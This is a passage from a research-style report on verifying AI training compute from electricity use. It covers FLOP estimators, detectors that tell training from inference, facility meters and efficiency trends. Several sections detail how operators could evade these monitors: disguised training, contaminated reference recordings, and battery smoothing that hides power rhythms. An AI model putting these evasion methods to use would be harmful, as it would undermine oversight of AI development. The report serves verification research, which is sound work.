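*Estimating LLM Training FLOPs on the Nvidia Jetson Orin Nano* describes a first version of such an estimator on a small single-board computer. The estimator subtracted the energy that the board used for memory traffic and overhead, then divided the rest by a fixed energy per operation, r. This amounts to solving P = rF + P0 for F, with r taken from runs of known size. The average error was 4.5% on 21 small training runs.

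The experimenter then built a 2026 version on two linked V100s, data-center chips from the generation before the A100. The runs trained small language models on random text in 88 configurations, which differed in model width and depth, text length and the amount of text processed at once. The experimenter used two-thirds of the configurations to set the estimator's constants and the rest to test it, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

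The estimates had a median error of 15.1% when the inputs were power, memory activity and traffic between the two chips, and 12.9% with power alone. A small neural network that used all three signals reduced the median error to 10.4%. A power reading is therefore a fairly good guide to computation for honest runs of a familiar kind, and a regulator could use it to spot a company whose reports were wrong by a factor of two.

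The experimenter next tried to make the estimator underestimate computation. The strongest adversarial test raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst configuration the estimate was 41% too low. With that error, a 10^26 FLOP run would appear to be 5.9 × 10^25 FLOP. The neural network, the most accurate method on non-adversarial runs, was also the most susceptible to manipulation. In a separate test, the monitoring program recorded one run as four smaller ones, which would matter for a per-run threshold.

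(This 41% has nothing to do with the 0.41 from the A100 study. One is a share of the run's true size, and the other is a share of the chip's capacity.)

### Why the two results differ

Average error describes a typical run, but an operator who wants to cheat can test many configurations in private and use the one that the estimator underestimates most. Even when nobody is cheating, the error on a single run can be much larger than the average. In the single-board experiment, the average error was 4.5%, but in 59% of the random divisions at least one of the seven test runs was off by more than 10%.

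The V100 estimator also had an easier task. Every run used 16-bit arithmetic, so number format, which had the largest effect on the A100, couldn't skew its estimates. Each period contained a single training run, and that run used all the energy above the overhead. If an operator hides training beside other work, the verifier has to determine how much energy each used. The estimator's readings also came from software on the machine, and the test's rules barred the adversary from interfering with them.

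Adversarial tests can underestimate the worst case, while bounds can overestimate it. The 41% is the worst result that one person found while playing both the verifier and the cheater, with every strategy limited to twice the usual chip time. A more determined team could well find something worse. If the measured ranges are right, β is likely to overstate what an operator can do, because it covers every strategy within those ranges, including some that may be impossible. A verifier can reasonably rely on the average error to screen honest companies, but needs the bound to assure a rival government that nobody is cheating.

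The two methods could be combined. An estimator calibrated on a site's declared work would narrow the range of r for that work, much as re-execution does, without requiring the operator to hand over all the data. But the operator would supply the calibration runs, and could choose ones that make honest work appear to need more energy than it does. Re-executing some of those runs would be a way to check them.

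### From one chip to a facility

According to Epoch AI's *Power Demands of Frontier AI Training*, the largest training runs now draw more than 100 MW. That is roughly 270,000 times the power of one fully loaded A100, the chip used for most of the figures above, which draws about 370 W.

If every chip in the building is identical and uses the same number formats, both limits add up across the chips, and the formula for β applies unchanged to the site's average utilization. Facilities are rarely this uniform. They may contain several generations of chips running different jobs in different formats, and the operator decides which chips do the declared work. For this reason, the A100 researchers leave a precise bound for many chips as an open question.

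Overhead is also harder to estimate for a building than for a chip, since a facility meter includes cooling, power conversion and networking. The 29,000-chip site draws about 35 MW. If the verifier's estimate of overhead is uncertain by 5% of that total, the uncertainty is 1.7 MW, or 60 W per chip, which is more than the whole 41.2 W range in the A100 study. At 0.51 picojoules per hidden operation, 1.7 MW could power about 12% of the site's capacity, or 3 × 10^25 operations over 100 days, before counting any uncertainty about the declared work. Separate meters on the cooling supply would remove much of the uncertainty about overhead. Newer chips probably use less energy per operation than the A100, in which case more computation could go undetected at the same level of uncertainty.

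In a facility with thousands of chips, errors from random differences between chips largely cancel out, but the error from a wrong assumption about every chip's clock speed does not.

The shape of the power trace might also help limit how much work could be hidden. β depends only on the total energy and allows the energy per operation and the overhead to change freely from moment to moment. Real chips can't change their power instantly, their clocks follow set rules, and an operator may have declared a timetable for its work. A verifier who modeled these constraints could probably rule out some of the hidden work that the total alone allows, but nobody has calculated how much. So far, researchers have mostly used the shape of the trace to identify the kind of work a chip is doing.

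No published measurement shows how wide the range would be at a working AI data center. Kimpson and colleagues simulated one because measurements from whole facilities are proprietary. To measure the range, researchers would need an operator willing to run jobs of known size in a hall with trusted meters, vary the clock speed and cooling, and let them compare the energy used with the computation done.

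## Telling training from permitted work

Total energy use can't distinguish training from busy inference, so four studies published in 2026 tested detectors that use moment-to-moment changes in power draw. Three measured real chips, at most eight at a time, and the fourth simulated a whole facility.

### Why training has a rhythm

A training step begins with a forward pass, in which the chips run the model on a batch of text. In the backward pass they work out how each weight should change, and the optimizer update then applies the changes. The chips in a run go through these stages together, so the site's power draw drops whenever they wait for one another to exchange results. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 50,000-chip job that might draw 35 MW while calculating and 7 MW while communicating.

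During inference, chips first read the user's prompt (prefill) and then generate the answer (decode). A busy service processes many requests at once and adds or removes some at every step, so the amount of work keeps changing. Separate copies of the model also don't need to run in sync. Power draw therefore fluctuates, but usually without a regular pattern. Exceptions include bulk jobs that repeat the same calculation on a long queue of documents.

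A single reading of a chip's activity is much less useful for identifying training than a pattern over time. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari ran non-training work on an H100 in 286 configurations. In 101 of them, the chip did about as much arithmetic per byte fetched from memory as it does in training.

### Learning what training looks like

The most direct way to build a detector is to give it labeled examples of training and of other work. Rahman and Tajdari took this approach, reading nine on-chip counters, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second. They made 1,404 recordings, totaling about 117 chip-hours, on nine models of Nvidia chip. Their classifier was a random forest, a set of decision trees that vote on the answer, and it used 166 statistics computed over each 30-second window.

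The classifier correctly labeled 98.2% of windows in recordings it had not been trained on. It caught 98.9% of training windows and wrongly flagged 3.1% of the others. The paper presents these as results for undisguised work, but they cover 1,396 of the 1,404 recordings, so they must include most of the 421 disguised ones. A separate test used only undisguised work and gave the classifier no examples of the workload being tested. Accuracy averaged 97.6%, so "about 98%" is a fair figure for an honest operator.

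Despite that accuracy, the classifier's alarms would be less reliable where training is rare. About 62% of the recordings were of training. If hidden training made up only 1% of the windows, about a quarter of the alarms would be correct.

The classifier was at least 99% accurate on an unfamiliar chip model when it had examples from eight others. When its examples came from a single consumer chip, its accuracy on data-center chips often fell below 50%. A verifier would therefore need recordings from many kinds of chip, but perhaps not from every site.

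Rahman and Tajdari also tested 20 families of disguise, each time leaving that family out of the classifier's examples. Detection fell below 90% for five families and to 43% for the hardest. The classifier caught each of the four families that spread training over several chips at least 99.6% of the time, which is encouraging because a large run needs many chips. But the largest machine in the study was a single server with eight chips, so the results are weak evidence about thousands of chips linked across a building.

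Some disguises increased power use outside the chip. In a desktop computer metered at the wall socket, the components other than the chip drew 68 to 80 W during ordinary work and 180 to 230 W during several of the disguised runs. The chip's own counters did not record this extra power, so an outside meter can add evidence even when no one has tampered with the counters.

Gargiulo and Kulp used an off-chip current probe to make 930 five-second recordings of one H200 chip as it ran 25 kinds of non-AI work and 17 open language models with 4 to 21 billion parameters. Their random forest classifier first separated AI from other work, then training from inference. The 97% accuracy mentioned earlier is for language models that were not in the classifier's training data.

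Two features of the recordings limit what that figure shows. The researchers adjusted their settings so that every five-second training recording contained a complete optimizer update, the easiest part of training to recognize. A large run with longer steps could go five seconds without an update. The inference recordings contained only prefill, although a chatbot spends much of its time on decode.

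Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. When tested on disguises left out of the examples it had learned from, the classifier still caught at least 99% of recordings for three of the four kinds, but only 48% to 88% for the fourth. A second test, which looks for the optimizer update directly, raised detection of the fourth kind to at least 98%. The researchers chose this test's threshold so that it raised no false alarms on the recordings used to set it, but it did raise some on recordings they had held back.

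All four disguises slowed training by 28% to 69%. An operator using one would need about 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time for the same training, so disguising the kind of work makes the run larger.

The 43% and the 48% to 88% are not a fair comparison of counters and probes. The evaders in the counter study had examined an earlier version of the classifier, while those in the probe study had not tuned their disguises to the detector. The studies also used different chips and recording lengths.

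A retest by another researcher suggests that this kind of detector may not transfer easily. Kimpson rebuilt Gargiulo and Kulp's two classifiers from their published recordings and applied them to his own H200 data. The version trained only on undisguised work completely missed one hidden training run. The version trained on both undisguised and disguised work caught that run but labeled all of the permitted prefill as training. Kimpson's equipment sampled and filtered the current differently, and his rebuilt classifier reached only 91% accuracy on the original data, so the originals might have done better. Even so, the verifier could not have known in advance which mistake to expect.

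### Learning what permitted work looks like

Kimpson's detector, by contrast, learns only the operator's declared work and flags anything that differs from it. To evade it, an operator would have to make training look like the declared work, which is harder than making it look unlike the verifier's examples of training. Scher and Thiergart had proposed this kind of check for international agreements, but Kimpson found no earlier experiment that tested it with off-chip signals.

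Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of the current drawn by one H200, at about 200,000 samples a second, while the chip idled, served a small language model, trained it or did non-AI work. The detector is an isolation forest, an algorithm that repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual window of data is isolated after fewer splits than a typical one, so it gets a higher score. He fitted the forest to recordings of permitted work, then used separate recordings of permitted work to set the alarm threshold at the score that 5% of their windows exceeded.

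The monitor scores a new five-second window every second and raises an alarm when three of five consecutive windows score above the threshold. On a day reserved for testing, Kimpson hid training inside permitted inference 192 times, for 5 seconds to 4 minutes at a time. He excluded four episodes that the recording cut short, and the monitor caught all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3.0 seconds. In 47 of the 188, an alarm was already on when the training began. He counted these as caught because the alarm was off most of the time between episodes, but they are weaker evidence that the monitor responds to a new attempt.

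These results are very good for a detector given no examples of what it has to find. But they come from one chip and a model of 168 million parameters. Kimpson also did not adapt the hidden training to the detector or include the disguise that had weakened detection most in the two earlier studies.

An alarm from this monitor indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The monitor was in alarm 99.8% of the time during undeclared non-AI work. Those alarms are correct if the agreement requires the operator to declare everything, a realistic requirement for a site that serves a few known models. A cloud company that rents chips to thousands of customers couldn't list all their programs in advance, so a monitor like this would be in alarm almost constantly.

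The reference recordings are the weak point of this approach. If the verifier leaves a permitted kind of work out of them altogether, false alarms make the mistake obvious. With only decode in the recordings, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. But when Kimpson left idling out of the recordings that define normal work and kept it in those that set the threshold, the threshold rose so far that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no alarms on permitted work, so a verifier would have had no sign of the problem.

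Training in the reference recordings has the same effect. A minute and a half of training mixed into 28 minutes of threshold recordings completely hid one of the runs. Inspectors would therefore have to be present during the recordings and be sure what the chip is running. They would also need to return on several days, because references made in a single session flagged 29% of permitted inference from other days.

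The verifier can test the monitor by occasionally running known training and checking whether the monitor flags it. This training has to resemble what an operator might hide, because with the contaminated threshold, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training windows while missing the hidden run.

### False alarms across thousands of chips

Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. If 10,000 chips each had such a monitor and their false alarms were independent, inspectors would receive

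10,000 chips × 24 hours ÷ 8.8 hours ≈ 27,000 false alarms a day.

A single alarm is very little evidence for that number. The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours. It ran decode for only 28 minutes, without an alarm, and did no prefill that day. The table shows how much the estimate could change. The range in the second and third rows is the 95% confidence interval for a rate estimated from one random event, and the last row uses Kimpson's upper bound for decode.

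| Assumed rate | False alarms per chip per hour | Per day on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|
| As measured, mostly on an idle chip | 0.11 | 27,000 |
| Low end of the range | 0.003 | 700 |
| High end of the range | 0.63 | 150,000 |
| Upper bound for a chip generating answers | 6.3 | 1.5 million |

Nobody could investigate even 700 alarms a day individually, so the verifier would have to wait until many chips were in alarm at once. If each false alarm lasted ten seconds, about 3 of the 10,000 chips would be in alarm at any moment at the measured rate. If the false alarms were also independent, 20 chips would be in alarm at once by chance only about once in 90 years, while a training run on 1,000 chips would set off more than 20 alarms within seconds.

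This rule would still work at the highest rate in the table. About 175 chips would be falsely flagged at any moment, give or take about 13. A hidden run on 290 chips, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, would raise the count to more than 450.

But false alarms on neighboring chips are unlikely to be independent, because the chips in a hall share cooling and power, and the operator may update the software on all of them in one night. Kimpson's detector flagged 0.1% of idle windows on the test day and 9% on the next. If a similar change affected a whole hall, about 900 of 10,000 chips would be falsely flagged at once, three times as many as the 290-chip run would set off.

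A short test could remove some of this uncertainty. If 100 monitored chips did permitted work for 30 hours without a false alarm, the verifier could be 95% confident that independent false alarms occurred at a rate below one per 1,000 chip-hours. False alarms with shared causes would take longer to measure, because 100 chips in one hall provide only one sample of that day's conditions. The recordings would have to continue for weeks and include software updates, hot days and changes in demand.

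The verifier could also meter a cable that feeds many chips, so that their signals add together. On a cable that feeds N chips, changes that the chips make together grow in proportion to N, while unrelated fluctuations grow only as the square root of N. With 10,000 chips, a shared rhythm gains a factor of 100 over the unrelated fluctuations. The rhythm also changes the power draw by a larger fraction when chips work together, because they have to wait for one another. On a single A100, Kimpson and colleagues found a change of only about 0.4%. And with one meter for the whole site, the verifier makes one decision instead of one for each of 10,000 chips.

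### Finding the rhythm at the main feed

Kimpson and colleagues worked out what such a meter could detect at their simulated facility. In their model, a large training run repeats a cycle every 0.7 to 2 seconds. Power is high for 55% to 80% of each cycle and about 30% lower for the rest. The cycle's length drifts, as it does in real runs when a chip overheats or a network link gets congested. Eight smaller training and fine-tuning jobs run in the background and account for a tenth of the peak power.

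The comparison case has the same background jobs, but inference takes the place of the large run. The researchers gave inference large, irregular fluctuations at speeds similar to those of training to make the two hard to tell apart.

The detector is a Viterbi tracker, a method borrowed from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strong each of 23 possible rhythms is in each frame. It then looks for the best path through the frames, where a path picks one rhythm per frame:

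score = (total contrast along the path − steps moved between rhythms) ÷ number of frames

Contrast measures, on a logarithmic scale, how far the chosen rhythm stands out from the others in its frame. Because the steps are subtracted, a rhythm that drifts slowly scores higher than one that jumps. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of the recordings without training would exceed it.

When the operator wasn't hiding anything, the tracker detected every run with little or moderate drift and 96% of runs with the most drift. A simpler test that looks for a fixed rhythm detected 98% of runs with no drift, 59% with slight drift and 23% with moderate drift.

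The meter must take at least two readings a second and average each one over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. It fell to 32% when each reading was a one-second average, however often the meter reported, because averaging over a whole cycle smooths out the changes within it. Many meters have an electronic filter that removes fast changes before sampling, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second.

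The researchers tested eight kinds of disguise in 46 settings, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of runs in 43 of them. The most effective disguise hid 73% of five-minute recordings, so they also tested whether longer observation would help. A day has 288 five-minute windows, so with a 1% false-alarm rate, all-day monitoring would wrongly flag about three windows every day at a site doing only permitted work.

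The proposed test combines the scores from successive windows. For each window, p is the share of training-free windows that scored at least as high, and the test converts it into a factor of 1 ÷ (2√p). A typical window has p = 0.5 and a factor of about 0.7, while a window with p = 0.01 has a factor of 5. The test multiplies the factors and raises an alarm when the product exceeds 1,000, which takes only five windows in a row with p = 0.01. At an honest site the factors average 1, so if the windows are independent, the chance that the product ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in a thousand, however long the verifier watches. In 2,000 simulated days without a large run, the test raised three false alarms.

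Against the most effective disguise, this test caught 44% of runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Longer monitoring would hardly have helped. Of the 200 runs, 26 were still undetected after a day, and 25 of those showed no upward trend in the product and would probably never have been caught.

Although the disguise didn't slow the chips down, it made training less effective, so the operator needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. Careful tuning reduced the increase to 81%. At 93%, a 100-day run on 29,000 chips would take about 193 days and use nearly twice the energy. The researchers measured the increase on a model with only 30 million parameters, so it could be quite different at the scale that matters for an agreement.

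The training half of the simulation rests on published measurements. It may understate the signal, since its 30% drop in power is smaller than the 80% drop that Jensen and colleagues report for an H100. But real power cycles can be slower than the simulated ones. The largest dips in a power trace that Jensen and colleagues used to test their equipment came about 22 seconds apart, while the tracker searched only for cycles of 0.6 to 3.3 seconds. It could search for slower ones if it used longer frames.

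The false-alarm rates depend on the inference half, which is much less certain because the researchers designed it themselves and haven't compared it with measurements. The researchers also simulated several loads that weren't training but had a regular cycle, including a non-AI program, inference requests arriving in regular bursts, and an oscillation in a chip's power controller. These loads were labeled as training at least 97% of the time by classifiers more elaborate than the tracker. A verifier would have to learn which regular cycles a site already has, as gravitational-wave researchers do when they list known interference from their own instruments.

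The method also assumes that the site is allowed to run only inference and small training jobs. If an agreement permitted some large runs, the meter would detect their rhythm too. The verifier would then have to judge each run's size from its total energy use, which gives only a loose bound on the amount of computation.

### What grid equipment does to the signal

The power swings that could reveal training also cause problems for the electricity grid, so engineers are working to remove them. Generators can't follow a load that changes by tens of megawatts within a second. Jensen and colleagues cite a 2019 disturbance in which a load oscillating every four seconds damaged generators hundreds of miles away. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) describes recommendations that would let grid operators limit the size of such oscillations as a condition for connecting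 a data center. A data center operator could therefore install equipment that unintentionally hides training from a facility meter.

Jensen and colleagues built one such device, a unit with a battery and an electrical filter that sits between a rack of chips and the rest of the building. The battery charges when the chips' power drops and discharges when it rises. In tests on a 10 kW prototype, a sudden 80% drop in the chips' power became a gradual change over tens of seconds on the grid's side. If every rack had one, all the meters between the devices and the grid would record the smoothed load.

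Suppose the grid operator allows a site's power to change by at most 10% of its maximum per second. Under the control rule that Jensen and colleagues give, the battery would then shrink the power swings of a one-second cycle by a factor of about 60, so the swing between 35 and 7 MW would become less than half a megawatt. It would shrink the swings of a 22-second cycle by a factor of only about 3, so searching for slower cycles might work better at a site with batteries.

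The battery also smooths other fluctuations at similar speeds, so a precise enough meter might still pick out the smaller rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested something similar on a smaller scale. A filter that removed half of the swing around the rhythm lowered the tracker's detection rate by at most 2 percentage points, while one that removed 90% to 100% of it reduced detection to between 45% and 63% in the worst positions. They expect that a battery large enough to flatten the load completely would erase the signal, but they didn't simulate one.

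Not all smoothing equipment is that good yet. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026), a study of large batteries for data centers, calls high-performance smoothing an open challenge. A verifier shouldn't count on it remaining one, since developers have a strong incentive to solve the problem. Jensen and colleagues report that some proposed data centers have already been refused because of the instability training could cause.

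Moving the meter is a more dependable answer. The rhythm is still there between the battery and the chips, and the battery's own current carries it too, because the battery has to charge and discharge in time with the training. The right place for the meter depends on the equipment:

| Smoothing | Effect on a meter at the grid connection | Where the rhythm remains |
|---|---|---|
| Large battery at the site's substation | Rhythm weakened or gone | Main feeds behind the battery; the battery's own connection |
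| Battery in each rack or row | Rhythm weakened or gone, as on the main feeds | Inside the rack or row, between battery and chips |
| Capacitors in the rack's power supply, as in Nvidia's GB300 | Removes changes shorter than about 60 milliseconds | Everywhere, since a training cycle lasts much longer |
| Job start times shifted by a few seconds | Cycles of separate jobs partly cancel | Feeds that supply a single job |

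A battery at the substation is a minor problem for a verifier who already has access to the site, but batteries in the racks are a much bigger one. At 72 chips to a rack, monitoring 29,000 chips would take about 400 power meters, one per rack, instead of a handful, and all of them would be deep inside the operator's building. The verifier would lose much of a facility meter's advantage in cost and access.

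*Phase-Coordinated Model Predictive Control for AI Training Power Smoothing* (2026) proposes delaying the start of some training jobs by a few seconds so that one job's power peaks coincide with another's dips. This works best with several jobs of similar size. It would do little to hide one run that dominates a site, because no other job there would be large enough to offset its power swings.

Data centers are also becoming better able to vary their power use over minutes and hours. Nvidia's DSX Flex system has cut power use by 25% during grid stress without interrupting critical work, according to S&P Global (2026). Infocity reports that Nvidia, Google and Emerald AI have formed an alliance to promote data centers that move heavy computing to the night or switch temporarily to batteries or diesel when the grid is short of power.

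Changes this slow shouldn't hide a one-second rhythm. Chips running at lower power would probably take longer on each step, but the tracker can follow a moderate shift in the rhythm. Methods that rely on a site's total energy are affected more, because a grid meter misses whatever the diesel generators supply, and batteries shift when the site appears to use power.

Flexible loads could be most disruptive for a monitor that has learned only permitted work. When the grid operator asks for a cut, thousands of chips reduce their power together, and permitted inference may no longer resemble the reference recordings. The monitors could then all raise false alarms at once, just as they would if a large training run had started. To prevent this, inspectors would also have to record permitted work at reduced power. They could also get the times of these requests directly from the grid operator instead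 of relying on the data center to explain the change in power.

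## Efficiency gains, small runs and distributed training

A training run that is easy to detect from its power use today may be hard to detect in a few years. Better algorithms let developers build an equally capable model with fewer operations, and better chips use less energy per operation. Developers can also improve a finished model with a little extra computation, or spread a run over many sites. If a trend weakens only power monitoring, a verifier can add another method, but if it weakens every method that counts computation, including company reports and chip inventories, the rule itself may have to change.

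### How fast the power for a given capability falls

Researchers measure algorithmic progress by how quickly the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls. Their estimates vary widely, partly because they define performance differently.

Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to research by Epoch AI and several university groups, cited by S&P Global, the computation needed for a given level of pretraining performance has halved about every eight months since 2012, a factor of 2.8 a year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the yearly factor between 2 and 6, based on a 2024 study.

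Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured capability by benchmark scores, which are closer to what an agreement would try to limit. They combined 38 benchmarks into one scale, placed 179 models on it, and related each model's score to its training computation:

C = k × ln(F) + b

- C is the model's capability score.
- F is its training computation in FLOP.
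- k is how much the score rises when developers use more computation with the same algorithms and data.
- b is the quality of those algorithms and data.

The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The computation needed to reach a given score therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6, each year.

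This estimate is very sensitive to k. Using only the newest of the three Llama generations gives 20× a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 7× to 50×, though the researchers are suspicious of that result. Their overall range is 1× to 50× a year. When they followed the models with the best algorithms instead of the highest scores, their central estimate was 9× a year.

Small runs may benefit much less from better algorithms. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), algorithms for runs of about 10^16 FLOP may have become only 20 times as efficient in a decade, not 22,000 times as estimated earlier. Those runs are a hundred million times smaller than the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP, so this is weak evidence about the runs a verifier would care about.

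Energy efficiency is improving more slowly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts the gain from Moore's law, the long-run trend in chip manufacturing, at 32 times a decade, or 1.4 times a year. AI hardware may be improving faster. In S&P Global's example, 2,000 Blackwell chips drawing 4 MW replace 8,000 H100-generation chips drawing 15 MW. If the generations are two years apart, efficiency rises about 1.9 times a year.

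Nvidia claims that its next platform, Vera Rubin, does ten times as much work per watt as Blackwell, but its claim about training is more modest. It expects Rubin to train some models with a quarter as many chips. Each chip draws roughly twice as much power, so the same run would need about half the power.

Operators can also get more training out of the chips they already have. Hardwareluxx's *MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that software tuning alone raised the performance of Nvidia's hardware by 20% to 85% in the latest round of an industry test of training speed.

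The power needed for a fixed capability falls each year by the product of the hardware and algorithmic improvement factors. Hardware improves by a factor of 1.4 a year, so algorithmic progress of 2.8 times a year cuts the power needed by a factor of about 4 each year, and progress of 6 times a year cuts it by a factor of about 8. The table applies these rates to a run that needs 40 MW today, assuming it always takes the same number of days.

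| Algorithmic progress per year | Combined fall in power per year | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.4 times | 28 MW | 20 MW | 14 MW |
| 2.8 times | 4 times | 10 MW | 2.5 MW | 0.6 MW |
| About 6 times | 8 times | 5 MW | 0.6 MW | 0.08 MW |
| 20 times | 28 times | 1.4 MW | 0.05 MW | 0.002 MW |

The last figure, 2 kW, is the power of one or two chips, which is hard to believe and a good reason not to extend the fastest estimates very far. But even if efficiency improved only fourfold a year, the power needed for the run would drop to 10 MW within a year, and searches for undeclared sites become much less reliable below that size.

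A large training run can need little power. In August 2026, Marin, an open research project that started at Stanford, began training a model with 535 billion parameters on 11 racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls it the largest open, live training run in history. Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026) gives the planned total as about 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP over three months. At about 196 kW a rack, including cooling, the run draws roughly 2.2 MW. Its planned total is almost three times the draft treaty's limit, but it uses less power than many factories.

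### Which part of the problem belongs to power readings

If efficiency improves by a factor of 4 each year, the power needed to train a model of fixed capability falls by a factor of 16 in two years. Algorithmic progress accounts for a factor of 8 and hardware for a factor of 2. Because of the algorithmic progress, a verifier would have to lower a 10^26 FLOP threshold to 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP to catch the same model, whether it relied on meters, company reports or chip counts. Most of the lost ability to detect such models therefore affects every method that counts computation, including power monitoring.

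Only the factor of 2 is specific to power, and a verifier can often correct for it. At a declared site, inspectors know which chips the operator has and can update the conversion from energy to FLOP. If the agreement tracks new chips, an undeclared site would have only old ones, and its operator could improve efficiency only by tuning the software.

Algorithmic progress is harder to offset because better algorithms also run on old chips. *How to Catch a GPU* lists four proposed agreements that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of computation. One sets the limit at 10^24 FLOP, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27. To keep covering the same capability, a limit of 10^27 would have to fall to 10^26 after 2.2 years if algorithmic efficiency grew by a factor of 2.8 a year, or after 1.3 years if it grew by a factor of 6. On H100s, a 100-day run at 10^27 FLOP would draw about 350 MW, a thousand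 times as much as one at 10^24. Power monitoring could therefore help enforce a 10^27 limit for several years, but it is already of little use for finding violations of a 10^24 limit.

### Do growing frontier runs solve the problem?

Supporters of power monitoring can reply that the largest runs keep getting larger. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the computation used to train the most compute-intensive models has grown about fivefold a year. If energy efficiency improved by a factor of 1.4 a year, the power needed for these runs would grow about 3.5-fold a year, and frontier runs would go from 40 MW to about 500 MW in two years.

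Companies are still building at that scale. Hardwareluxx puts xAI's Colossus 2 site at 550,000 AI chips. The Financial Times reported that ByteDance is training a model with up to 10 trillion parameters, more than three times as many as Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, but Reuters could not verify the report (*ByteDance targets mega AI model that could match Mythos scale, FT reports*). S&P Global expects efficiency to slow the growth in electricity use without stopping it, because companies use more computation when it is cheaper.

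How reassuring this is depends on whether the danger lies at the frontier or at a fixed level of capability. The main danger may be that one country builds a model far ahead of everyone else's and uses it to overwhelm their defenses. In that case, power readings stay useful while rivals are still racing, because the violator needs a very large run to overtake them. But if a model becomes dangerous once it can guide someone through building a biological weapon, the size of the largest run doesn't matter, because the run needed to reach that ability gets smaller each year.

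A successful agreement would also weaken the reply. If every party kept its runs below a cap, frontier runs would stop growing, and a violator could pull ahead with a run only slightly larger than the cap. The parties' own models would keep improving too. Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would raise capability by about 0.3 units a year with computation held constant, compared with 0.55 for the frontier as a whole. On those figures, a cap on computation would slow progress by a little less than half.

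Progress might slow more than that, since researchers may need large experiments to find and test better algorithms. An agreement could also restrict the research itself. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends studying how much such restrictions would slow the fall in the computation needed, but doesn't give an estimate.

### What small runs can add

Developers can improve a finished model with far less computation than it took to train. One way is fine-tuning, which continues training on a smaller, carefully chosen set of examples. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 72-billion-parameter model on 14.8 billion tokens, about 1.3% of the number they used in pretraining. They report significant progress on tests that are usually hard for models with pretraining alone. The fine-tuned model scored 26.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 19.1% for K2-Chat, a chat model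 of similar size. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of fine-tuning, because the two models also had different pretraining.

The fine-tuning took about 6.4 × 10^21 FLOP, assuming six operations per parameter per token. Sixteen H100s could do that in 12 days while drawing about 19 kW. The fine-tuning would be well within the draft treaty's limit of 10^23 FLOP on further training.

Some fine-tuning methods need less computation because they train only a small set of added weights. The MLPerf tests include one such task on a 70-billion-parameter model, and companies submitted results from machines with just eight chips. The test measures how fast the chips finish, so it doesn't show how much capability the tuning adds.

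In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually more capable one. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the computation in the final run is a poor guide to what such a model can do. Much of its ability comes from computation that someone else used to train the original model. An operator with access to a strong model may therefore reach a given capability with less computation than the estimate of 6 times a year implies.

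In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens the behavior that led to its best attempts. Developers use it to build reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In Ho and colleagues' data, every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 scored 0.51 units higher than the company's GPT-4o, nearly a year's progress at the average rate.

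The researchers also found that the rate of progress almost doubled in the spring of 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But the change began several months before reasoning models became common, so these models can't explain all of it. The scores support the claim that reinforcement learning adds a lot of capability, but they don't show how much computation it used.

A developer can also leave the model unchanged and let it use more computation on each answer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes can improve a system's outputs. Limits on training computation do not cover this, because no training takes place.

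| Method | Evidence of added capability | Would a limit on training computation catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Reported gains after training on 1.3% as many tokens as pretraining | Usually not, unless the limit on further training is very low |
| Distillation | Hard to separate from the ability of the original model | It would count the new model's training but miss the computation behind the original |
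| Reinforcement learning | Reasoning models advanced the frontier after October 2024 | Only if the run is large and the rule counts the model's attempts as training |
| Extra inference | Better outputs from an unchanged model | No |

These are mostly gaps in the rule, since even an honest company report of training FLOP would miss the same small runs as a power meter. Of the eight proposals that *How to Catch a GPU* compares, only the draft treaty sets a numerical limit on further training. Another would require a license for changes that increase a model's capability, and regulators could check for such changes by testing the model.

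Reinforcement learning is also harder to identify from power readings, because many of the chips are generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is the same work an inference service does. In INTELLECT-2, a 2025 run that coordinated more than 800 machines, generating attempts took four times as much computation as training on them, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). A detector that looks for training's regular power pattern would find it on only a minority of the chips. A verifier with access to the declared software could still tell what the text was for.

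### One run across 23 large sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) distinguishes between training runs that large companies can spread across several of their own data centers and runs for which many small contributors can pool their chips over the internet. These two approaches affect power monitoring in almost opposite ways.

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* contains a detailed design of the first kind. It divides a 10 GW run among data centers near 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States, connected by a 4,800 km ring of dedicated fiber-optic cable. The run would last about 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 FLOP, roughly 100 times the training compute of Grok 4.

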